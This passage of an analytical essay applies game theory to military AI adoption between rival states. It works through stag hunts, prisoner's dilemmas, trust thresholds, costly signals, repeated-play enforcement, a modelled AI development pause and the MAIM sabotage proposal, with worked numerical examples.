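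The following derivation extends their model and is not one of their results. It keeps A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, so g is still 1.6, and changes only how the harm arises.

Suppose first that each adopter adds its own harm *e* to both sides. Whether or not its rival adopts, adopting gains a state *g* and adds *e* to the harm it suffers. If *g* exceeds *e*, each state does better by adopting, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *e* exceeds *g*, each state does better by holding back and needs no agreement to do so. Oye uses the term "harmony" for a game like this, in which nobody gains by defecting.

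A purely private harm *d* leads to the same two games, because the adopter again compares *g* with a cost it can always avoid by not adopting. Neither case produces a stag hunt, because the rival's adoption never makes a state's own restraint pointless.

A harm might also arise only when both sides adopt. If that harm exceeds g, the game is chicken, because each state wants to adopt alone but does not want to adopt once the other has.

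| Type of harm | Size | Both restrain | Adopt alone | Restrain alone | Both adopt | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing (*c*) | 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| All-or-nothing (*c*) | 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 | Stag hunt |
| Additive (*e*) | 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Additive (*e*) | 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0 | Restraint is dominant |
| Private (*d*) | 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
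| Private (*d*) | 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3 | Restraint is dominant |
| Only if both adopt | 1 | 6 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Only if both adopt | 3 | 6 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 3 | Chicken |

Economists have found the same pattern in the supply of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. According to Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, the game depends on how individual contributions combine. They borrow the example of a dike around a circular island, where the lowest stretch determines how safe everyone is. Nobody gains by building higher than their neighbours, so the islanders are in a coordination game. All-or-nothing harm works the same way, because the less restrained state determines how safe both are. When a single large contribution is enough, as with discovering a vaccine, one party tends to provide it and the others benefit without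 contributing. Harm that needs two adopters is similar, because restraint by either state prevents it.

The 2026 post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In a reply to a reader, its author accepts that restraint would be the only equilibrium if the loser's AI could cause one too and the risk were high enough.

### Does a nuclear war count as all-or-nothing?

Even when a harm seems all-or-nothing, as with a single nuclear war that ruins both sides, a state compares g with the risk that its own adoption adds. Suppose that each state that automates its nuclear warning system creates an independent 1 percent chance of accidental war, and that such a war would do each side 200 units of harm on the scale used above. One state's automation adds an expected harm of 2. If the other state has already automated, it adds 1.98, because in 1 percent of cases the war would have happened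 anyway.

So the harm is almost perfectly additive. With g at 1.6, each state does better by keeping people in charge, whether or not its rival does. The game would be a stag hunt only if g fell between 1.98 and 2. If there is instead a 50 percent chance of a disaster with a harm of 4, the first state to automate adds 2 to the expected harm and the second adds only 1. The game is then a stag hunt, because 1.6 lies between 1 and 2. On these assumptions, stag hunts arise mainly when a single adopter is likely to cause the harm.

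This is fairly good news for nuclear command, because a state that can retaliate after an attack probably gains little from speed. It is less good for weaker nuclear powers that doubt they could retaliate, because their g is probably larger and may exceed the risk they add. If it does, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma even if the United States and Russia were not.

The harm from a self-spreading cyber weapon might be closer to all-or-nothing. Once one state's malware had escaped and was rewriting itself faster than defenders could respond, a second release might do little further harm. Flash war looks more like chicken, because either state could prevent it by slowing its own system, but each would rather the other did. These classifications are judgements, and a single system can cause several kinds of harm at once.

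### Which limits need an agreement

Where restraint is dominant, a state should keep the limit out of self-interest, without waiting for its rival to do the same. It also gains if the rival shows restraint. Governments can test whether restraint is dominant by asking whether they would still want the limit if they knew the other side would ignore it.

One experiment suggests that people do not reason so coolly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants to race, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. Players who chose unsafe development moved 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and immediately earned more. Each unsafe choice also raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds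 and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent made unsafe choices about as often as those who faced 60 percent, even though the harm was purely private and a higher risk should therefore have made them more careful. Their attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either, but their rival's behaviour did. After the rival made an unsafe move, the odds of an unsafe reply nearly doubled in the fullest statistical models. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

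The researchers had not planned the analysis of rivals' moves, and the players were not governments. The race was also about development, and it had several rounds, which gave players reasons to respond to each other that a single choice would not. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a state will look after its own safety once the private harm is large enough, because its leaders may react to the rival instead.

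In a prisoner's dilemma, a limit needs an agreement that deters cheating, either through penalties or through the prospect of repeated dealings. Fast targeting and drone swarms probably fit this case, because an adopter gains a large advantage over a slower rival. Harms that fall only on the adopter can also lead to a prisoner's dilemma. A state can in principle protect itself against unreliable software by testing it, but if it gains 1.6 from haste and loses only 1 from the failures, it will accept the failures. So will its rival, and both end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both tested. Two states might therefore gain from an agreed testing standard even if neither cares about accidents on the other side.

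When harm of the same size is shared, each state gets only 4 if both adopt, so an agreement saves it 2 instead of 1. Cheating gains a state 0.6 in both cases, so sharing the harm makes an agreement more valuable but no easier to keep. An agreement is harder to keep if most of the harm falls on the other side. A state that bears only 0.5 of the harm from its own system gains 1.1 by cheating, however much its rival suffers.

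If the choice is a stag hunt, a limit needs only assurance that each state's rival will also hold back, and how much assurance a state needs depends on how much it would lose by trusting wrongly. In a game of chicken, assurance can do harm, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back has an incentive to go ahead. The rivals would have to agree on which of them gives way, or require both to slow down and punish either one that does not.

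The same two states can be in all of these games at once, over different uses of AI. This is a reason to negotiate limits separately for each use, as Katzke and Futerman suggest for narrower military systems. For example, a government that refuses to slow down its targeting may still be willing to keep people in charge of a nuclear launch.

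## How much trust does mutual restraint need?

In a stag hunt, the payoffs determine how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before holding back itself. In the last section's example, with *c* = 3, a state gets 6 if both hold back, 4.6 if it accelerates alone, 1.4 if it holds back alone and 3 if both accelerate. Abraham and colleagues note that their model leaves out uncertainty about what the other country wants or will do.

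Let *t* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is the better choice if

6*t* + 1.4(1 − *t*) ≥ 4.6*t* + 3(1 − *t*)

which simplifies to 1.4*t* ≥ 1.6(1 − *t*), or *t* ≥ 1.6/3, about 53 percent. The 1.6 is *g*, the value of getting ahead, and the 3 is *c*, the shared harm. In general, restraint gains a state *c* − *g* if its rival holds back and loses it *g* if the rival does not, so the threshold is *g*/*c*. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive a cutoff for any stag hunt, and with these payoffs it gives the same answer.

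The threshold varies widely with *c*. If *c* were 2, a state would have to be 80 percent sure that its rival would show restraint, but if *c* were 16, 10 percent would be enough. A state can also lower the threshold by making itself harder to exploit, which is Jervis's point about states that could survive a rival's cheating. For example, if both sides keep good conventional defences, so that *g* falls from 1.6 to 0.6, each needs to be only 20 percent sure.

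The calculation changes a little if the second adopter also adds harm. In the earlier example, the first state to automate adds 2 to the expected harm and the second adds 1. A state that holds back then gains 0.4 if its rival does too and loses 0.6 if the rival automates, so the threshold is 60 percent.

### The safer bet

A state that has no idea what its rival will do might treat restraint and acceleration as equally likely. A 50 percent chance that the rival will show restraint is just short of the 53 percent the state needs, so it should accelerate. Because accelerating is the better choice at even odds, game theorists call mutual acceleration risk dominant in a symmetric game like this one, even though mutual restraint would give both sides twice the payoff.

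Restraint is risk dominant only if *c* is more than twice *g*, or above 3.2 in this example. A stag hunt requires only that *c* be above 1.6, as shown in the last section. When *c* is between 1.6 and 3.2, each state would keep a limit if it were sure the other would too, but would break it if it thought the other equally likely to keep or break it.

Risk dominance matters most when states have slightly inaccurate intelligence about the payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, cite Carlsson and van Damme's finding that, under certain conditions, players who each see the true payoffs with a small error will choose the risk-dominant action. These small errors can therefore rule out the better equilibrium.

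### How a small doubt spreads

Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that peace requires mutual trust. Suppose everyone knows that state A would keep a mutual limit, but A sees only a 40 percent chance that B would. A therefore accelerates. B can predict this, so it accelerates too, even if it would have preferred to keep the limit.

In this example A has serious doubts about B. Baliga and Sjöström show that a much smaller doubt can have the same effect. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Building has a cost, which may be political or moral as well as financial, and each government knows only its own. A government that builds alone gains μ from its advantage, and one that is caught without the weapon loses *d*. If *p* is the probability that the rival builds, a government builds when its cost is below

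(1 − *p*)μ + *pd*

Suppose, for example, that μ is 0.4, *d* is 10, and each government's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. A government with a cost below 0.4 builds regardless of what its rival does, and each government has a 5 percent chance of being this type.

Every other government knows this, so each sees at least a 5 percent chance of being caught without the weapon. It builds if its cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.88. The probability that a government builds is then 11 percent, which raises the cutoff to about 1.46 and the probability to 18 percent. Repeating the reasoning raises the probability to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 percent. Every government builds, although there was a 95 percent chance that any one of them would have kept to a mutual ban. Nobody has made a mistake, and the leaders reason their way to this outcome before anyone has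 built anything.

The spiral continues only if there are always enough governments with costs just above the current cutoff. Baliga and Sjöström's exact condition is that *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *c* is the cost of building (not the shared harm) and *F*(*c*) is the probability that a government's cost is no higher than *c*. An even spread of costs meets the condition. It fails if most governments are known to be clearly reluctant. Suppose 5 percent of governments always build and the rest have costs between 5 and 7. The cutoff rises to 0.88 and stops there, because none of the remaining governments has a cost that low.

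The spiral also occurs only if each side is uncertain about the other. In the first example, if everyone knew that A's cost was 6, A could hold back despite the 5 percent risk. B would then have no reason to build unless it was one of the few governments that always build. One state can therefore protect both from the spiral by making its preferences unmistakable, provided the other is very unlikely to be an unconditional builder. A's openness did not help in the earlier case because A's doubts about B were too large.

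Neither the United States nor China seems to be that state. Outsiders know little about how much China's leaders want military AI, and Hegseth's "speed wins" memorandum makes his government look like one that sees very little downside to adopting it. The two countries' uncertainty about each other is probably closer to the even spread than to the bunched one, though nobody has measured it.

Fear can lead a state to back down as well as to escalate. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that one side's aggression encourages the other's when the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, aggression tends to make the other side back down, as in a game of chicken. Cyber operations may fit the first case, and a nuclear crisis presumably fits the second better.

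### When talk is enough

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in their 2004 model in which talk helps governments reach mutual restraint, even though each has a reason to doubt the other's promises. Every government in the model wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, so it has an incentive to promise restraint even if it doesn't intend to keep the promise.

Before deciding whether to build, each government calls itself a dove or a hawk. Those with the highest costs say "dove" and mean it. Those with the lowest costs, including the ones that always build, say "dove" and are lying. Governments in between say "hawk". What they do next depends on both messages:

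| Messages | What follows |
|---|---|
| Two doves | Sincere doves hold back and insincere ones build |
| One dove, one hawk | Both build |
| Two hawks | Neither builds |

Governments between the most aggressive and the most peaceful have a reason to say "hawk". They care most about doing the same as their rival, since they would hate to lack the weapon if the rival built it but would rather not build it if the rival didn't. Saying "hawk" guarantees that both sides make the same choice. Their honesty also helps everyone else. In the spiral, doubt spread from the most aggressive governments to the most peaceful through those in between. Once the governments in between identify themselves by saying "hawk", a government that hears "dove" knows it is not facing one of them, so doubt can no longer spread this way. If unconditional builders are rare enough, almost every exchange is between two sincere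 doves, and the chance of an arms race falls from 100 percent to nearly zero.

This is a proof that talk can work, but I would not read it as a guide to diplomacy. The same model also has one equilibrium in which restraint occurs only about half the time, and another in which everybody ignores the messages. Sincere doves also get cheated occasionally. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect.

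Promises about military AI can help most with uses that each government would forgo if it were sure the other would too. They do not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side already knows that the other gains by defecting. They also do not help when the problem is a faulty warning system, because a rival's good intentions do not prevent false alarms.

### Gestures an exploiter would not make

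A state whose promises are not believed can try to show it is trustworthy by doing something that an exploiter, a state that would break the limit even if its rival kept it, would be unwilling to do. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, calls this reassurance. It works if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. He relates the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

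Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use a version of Kydd's model with two rounds. The second round has these payoffs:

| | Trustworthy state | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 | 1 |
| Defects alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Restrains alone | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by a factor α, so a small α means low stakes. *t* is now the initial probability that the rival is trustworthy. If there were only one round, a trustworthy state would restrain itself only if *t* were at least 50 percent.

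An exploiter that pretends to be trustworthy in the first round gives up α, whatever its rival does. In return it can cheat a trustworthy rival in the second round and collect 2. Pretending is worthwhile only if α is less than 2*t*.

A trustworthy state that restrains itself in the first round gains α in that round and 2 in the second if its rival is trustworthy, but loses α if its rival is not. When *t* is below 50 percent, the state benefits on average from first-round restraint as long as α is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

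When *t* is one third, any α between 0.67 and 2 separates the two kinds of state, but when *t* is 10 percent, α has to be between 0.20 and 0.25. In theory, some gesture will work however little trust there is. But when trust is low, the gesture has to be small, and the state has much less room for error in choosing its size.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for money. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the first round had intermediate stakes. At low stakes, too many exploiters pretended to be trustworthy, and at high stakes, trustworthy players were afraid to cooperate in the first round.

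But players cooperated much less overall than the theory predicts. Even when they knew their partner had a two-thirds chance of being trustworthy, trustworthy pairs never cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in the second round. When the chance was one third, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time at intermediate stakes. Many players were more suspicious than the evidence justified, which cost them money. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round earned an expected $0.91, while defecting earned $0.65.

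Yoder and Haynes allow that defence officials might behave more rationally than the student players. But the students were told the exact odds and risked losing no more than a dollar or two, so it seems safer to treat the calculated thresholds as a minimum.

### Why software makes a poor gesture

A state that has stationed autonomous attack boats near a disputed strait could scrap half of them where its rival's satellites can watch. This would weaken a state planning to seize the strait more than one that only wanted to defend its coast, because the aggressor would lose boats it needed and could not quickly replace, while the defender might manage with missiles on land.

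The same state could instead delete the software that lets the boats attack without human approval. An aggressor could do the same but keep a copy and reinstall it the night before the attack, so it would give up almost nothing. In Kydd's terms, α is close to zero. The rival also could not see the deletion from outside, and inspectors would have trouble proving that no copy remained.

A rival may also misread a sincere gesture. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a game in which one state moves first and the other responds to what it sees. Visible restraint can make cooperation easier in this game. With the payoffs from the start of this section, a state that accelerates first can expect its rival to follow and get 3. If it holds back, it gets 6 from a trustworthy rival and 1.4 from an exploiter. It should hold back if it is at least 35 percent confident that its rival is trustworthy, compared with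 53 percent when both move at once.

The advantage of going first shrinks if the rival sometimes mistakes restraint for acceleration and accelerates too. A 10 percent chance of misreading raises the required confidence to 39 percent. If the chance of misreading is about 35 percent, the required confidence returns to 53 percent and going first no longer helps. Acemoglu and Wolitzky speculate that misreading is more likely when military actions are hard to observe, as in covert and cyber operations. A change to a drone's software would be at least as hard to observe, so a state that wants others to recognise its restraint probably has to show it through hardware, location or staffing.

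It also matters whether a state finds out that its rival has misread it. In a repeated version of the game, two peaceful states eventually learn to cooperate if both can see every misreading. If each sees only its own impressions of the other, they can become stuck in permanent conflict, and this remains a real possibility even when misreadings are very rare. This is a good argument for a channel through which a government can tell its rival what it thinks it has just seen.

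### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

Governments also spend a great deal on finding out what a rival is capable of, as opposed to what it wants or has done, and this information can make things worse. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams racing to build AI can go faster by taking less care. They found that when the teams are bitter enemies, disaster is more likely if each team knows how capable the others are.

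In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue that this result depends on assuming that the best performer always wins. In their model, two states race to deploy a dangerous military technology, and luck also affects who wins. Each state chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus that level. A parameter called decisiveness determines how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that harms both states.

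Learning a rival's capability can make states more or less careful, depending on the gap between them. States that find they are far apart can be more careful, because cutting corners on safety would not change who wins, while states that find they are close cut corners drastically. When the slightest lead is decisive, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by the degree of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a gap of 0.09 gives 0.1.

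When luck plays a larger part, closely matched states have less to gain from taking risks, and openness becomes safer than secrecy. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, capability ranges from 0 to 1.44, and the change comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

The model fits military adoption better than most race models do, because the danger comes from using the technology, though it still has a single winner. If small leads are rarely decisive in military adoption, as the last section argued, states would generally be safer knowing each other's capabilities. But both sides in an adoption competition field their systems, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's carelessness contributes to the risk. Each state then gains less safety from its own caution.

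The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Later events fit the model less well. In the model, states that discover a wide gap relax, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles. By the time intelligence improves, military programmes have budgets, factories and supporters, which the model does not include.

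*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, gives another reason to doubt that a wide gap between rivals is always reassuring. In this model, a state that is behind avoids risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or that the rivals are only moderately hostile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high, because a desperate laggard has little to lose and may gamble. Evidence that China was far behind in military AI might therefore calm Washington but alarm Beijing.

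A leader could try to make the laggard less desperate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. If the leader instead paid the laggard to stay out of the race, the laggard would fall further behind until the leader had no reason to keep paying. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, so the laggard does not have to rely on the leader's good faith.

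## Can the threat of retaliation hold an agreement together?

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need some threat of retaliation to keep to a limit, and the laggard's ability to resume racing is one such threat. States usually face the same rival year after year, so they have later chances to punish cheating that they wouldn't have if they faced each other only once.

If the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma are yearly, a state gets 6 each year when both sides hold back, 6.6 when it cheats alone, 3.4 when it alone holds back and 5 when both adopt. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, each state keeps to the limit until the other side breaks it, and then never returns to it. If both states follow this strategy, a state that cheats gets 6.6 in the first year and 5 in every later year, instead of 6 every year.

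Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor δ, which is today's value of a payoff of 1 that arrives next year. Permanent restraint is worth 6/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 6.6 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

δ ≥ (6.6 − 6)/(6.6 − 5) = 0.375

A government that values next year's security even half as much as this year's would therefore keep to the limit. Abraham and colleagues cite the folk theorem, the general result that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening future punishment if a game has no known end. The threat fails in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both sides cheat. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. An agreement that expires on a fixed date, with no prospect of renewal, has the same weakness.

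### Late discovery and false alarms

If cheating stays hidden for *n* years, the cheater collects 6.6 in each of those years before the punishment starts, and the condition for restraint becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.375. With δ at 0.9, the threat of punishment still deters cheating that would stay hidden for nine years (0.9⁹ = 0.387), but not for ten (0.9¹⁰ = 0.349). A less patient government, with δ at 0.7, would cheat if it expected to hide the cheating for three years.

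Detection can take as long as nine years in this example because cheating is fairly harmless. The cheater gains only 0.6 a year and builds no lasting advantage, so its rival can punish it just as well in the ninth year as in the first. Detection would have to be much faster if a few years of secret adoption left the rival too weak to respond.

Under the grim trigger, a single mistake also ends the agreement for good. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that one side wrongly accuses the other, the agreement will last 20 years on average. A milder punishment is often enough to deter cheating. If a state cheats for one year before its rival catches it, it gains 0.6 and then loses 1, or 0.9 after discounting, from a single year of mutual adoption. If the cheating stayed hidden for three years, the punishment would also have to last three. Afterwards both sides could return to the limit.

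The threat of retaliation works in theory because the players can stop adopting as easily as they started. Armed forces find it harder to stop, as the American missile build-up of the early 1960s showed, so a "temporary" suspension of a limit on drones might well become permanent.

### When one side can win for good

Repeated play also assumes that there will be a next round. Abraham and colleagues drop this assumption in a second version of their model. In each round, there is a probability *p* that nobody develops AGI. Otherwise one country gets it and the game ends with the payoffs of the one-shot race. Until then, each country earns returns from ordinary AI progress, which are C per round if both hold back, D if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone.

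With a grim trigger, restraint holds if

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](C − D) > (1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(F − D)

The left side is what a cheater gives up: freedom from the shared harm *c*, and the difference between restrained and unrestrained returns over all the rounds it can expect before AGI arrives. The right side is what it gains in the round it cheats: a better chance of winning outright if AGI arrives immediately, and a higher return if AGI does not.

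If the interim returns are all equal, and *g* is 1.6 and *c* is 1, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the condition reduces to *p* > 0.375. This is the same threshold as before because *p* takes the place of the discount factor. Punishment matters only if the game continues past the round in which the cheating happens. If there is a 70 percent chance that someone wins in the current round, *p* is 0.3 and the threat fails. The model also holds *p* fixed whatever the countries do. If cheating brought AGI closer, the rival would have less time to punish the cheater.

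*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing the AGI race with nuclear rivalry. When a nuclear-armed state can survive an attack and strike back, a first strike against it is unattractive, especially if the war would be very destructive. In the paper's model of the AGI race, the winner dominates its rival in every field, so the loser cannot strike back.

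Military adoption has no end point, so it is closer to the opposite case, in which *p* is near 1. The yearly returns then outweigh everything else, and restraint can hold as long as C is greater than D, meaning that both states are better off each year under the limit than in open competition. In a deadlock they are not better off under the limit, so no threat of retaliation will sustain it.

War is the main exception. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of a war that settles the rivalry. Each year then counts for 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 as much as the year before, and the threat of retaliation can deter cheating that stays hidden for up to six years instead of nine. The cheater's advantage in the war would reduce that figure further. The weapons most useful in a war both sides expect soon are therefore among the hardest to limit by threatening later punishment.

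### An agreement with a clock

Retaliation also has to come in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how much time there is, and how it changes, when two countries agree to pause frontier AI development. In the main example, the leader is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's advances. Absorption supplies 81 percent of its progress at first but dwindles to nothing as the gap closes. A follower that secretly resumed work would therefore need 12 months, rather than six, to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

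The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that begins later has the same starting point but more computing power. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 months after one year of full compliance and to 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

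Gan then works out whether the countries would keep to such a pause. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond, 1.0 in an open race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Monitoring reveals a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, so the chance of discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). After a discovery the other country restarts, and both are in an open race. Compliance pays if

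2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*))

which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. That corresponds to only a 32 percent chance of discovery. A cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if it fails, so a modest risk deters it.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept an *m* above 0.056. The two conditions together require a window of at least 6.89 months, and the follower's window falls below that at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

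| Version of the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
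| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Never possible |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, which raises the value of compliance from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and monitoring is worth more. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. The model no longer applies after that, because the pause would end before a secret programme could catch up. In the last row, the follower is still six months behind but can close the gap in 4.4 months, which is too short for cooperation to hold even at the start.

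The threat to restart must also be believable. It is believable in the main example because an open race is worth 1.0 to the country that responds, while waiting is worth only 0.6. Gan also tries a much more dangerous scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than race, so its threat is not believable. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable again, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. A greater shared danger can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, even though it gives rivals more reason to agree.

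Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures are judgements, so none of these dates is a forecast. The model also assumes that catching up with the leader during the pause is decisive, although in the same simulation a leader that ignored a breakout for the full 36 months and then restarted would still reach the final milestone first. The game covers a single round of decisions, so it leaves out punishments over many years, which might help an agreement, and false alarms, which might wreck it. Even when monitoring is just good enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

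The direction of the result is more convincing than the numbers. If the means of cheating keep growing while an agreement is in force, enforcement has to improve for the agreement to stay as strong as it was.

### How quickly could a state that held back respond?

Gan's pause covers development, along with any adoption that would make AI more capable. A limit on military use would let development continue. As commercial models improved each year and drone factories grew, the gap between what a state fielded and what it could field would widen, so a breakout in the agreement's fifth year would be a larger jump than one in its first. But the other side would also have better technology to respond with, so the outcome would depend largely on which side could deploy it faster.

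In the main example, a restart delay of more than about 5.1 months (12 − 6.89) rules out the agreement from the start. Military delays could easily be longer, judging by one contractor's estimate that certifying a replacement for Claude would take 12 to 18 months. But a cheater would face many of the same delays, and Gan's model of a research race does not include the cheater's delays.

Suppose each state needs 24 months to turn an available design for a drone swarm into a working force. If its rival notices nothing until the swarm appears, a state that cheats will have the only swarm for 24 months. If the rival notices the preparations after six months and immediately starts building its own swarm, the cheater's lead shrinks to six months. The rival also has 18 months to protest, bargain or strengthen its other defences before the cheater's swarm is ready.

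Suppose both states keep trained crews and tested designs in reserve and can field a swarm in three months. Even if one state cheats and the other notices only when the swarm appears, the lead lasts only three months, so each state has less to gain from cheating. Such reserves make an agreement more stable when a few months' lead is not enough to win a war.

The drawback is that they remove the warning, because a breakout that used to take two years of visible preparation now takes three months. Each side knows the other can break out that quickly. If three months are enough to win, or to destroy the other side's reserve before it is ready, both sides have a reason to mobilise at the first sign of trouble.

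Writers on nuclear disarmament have long argued about this question. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, notes that the idea of abolishing the weapons while keeping the ability to rebuild them appeals to the same logic of self-help that sceptics use against disarmament. Ford (2010), in a paper for the Hudson Institute, thought this ability deserved consideration as a way to deter breakout. O'Hanlon (2012), in a paper for Brookings, wanted any abolition treaty to contain clear rules on when major powers could rearm after a violation.

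The best-known objection is in Schelling's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). In a passage that the blog Marginal Revolution reproduced, he predicted that a dozen or more countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild their weapons, and lists of other countries' nuclear facilities to target. He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" because whoever rebuilt first could coerce the rest.

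Schelling's argument applies unevenly to military AI. Like Aschenbrenner's warning about a ban on nuclear weapons, it has less force for weapons such as drones, which are not decisive in small numbers. An attacker could also destroy a depot full of drones more easily than a trained model, because the model's owner can keep copies in many places. The safest reserve is probably one of people and software, with hardware that takes months to build, because it is hard to destroy in a surprise attack and too slow to use in one.

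People lose skills they do not use, so the agreement would have to permit exercises and trials. But practice for a response looks just like practice for a breakout.

Some limits could be abandoned overnight. If two states agree that a human must approve each strike, either could remove that step with a software change. The other could do the same the next day, so a cheater would gain little in peacetime. But cheating at the start of a war might bring a large advantage, and the threat of ending the agreement would then do little to deter it.

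### Enforcement by sabotage

A state might also threaten to disable the forbidden project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say that this threat already exists among the leading AI powers. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In their account, if one state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly at first and by open attack if necessary. Rivals would do this whether they expected the project to succeed or to escape control, because either outcome would threaten their survival.

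Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would fear the other's secret work. They write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They expect that threat to produce a stalemate without lengthy negotiations, though they also recommend agreed steps for escalation, open inspection, and data centres far from cities.

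The strongest criticism is that the punishment may be no worse than compliance. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. Suppose success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 10. If sabotage works with probability *s*, an attempt is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 10, so the threat deters only if sabotage works more than 90 percent of the time.

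In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis doubts that the threat of retaliation would hold an agreement together. He expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other, and both continued at a slower pace. A threat strong enough to deter might have to include targets unrelated to AI, which would make war more likely. He also thinks the plan for inspections is circular, because a state would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

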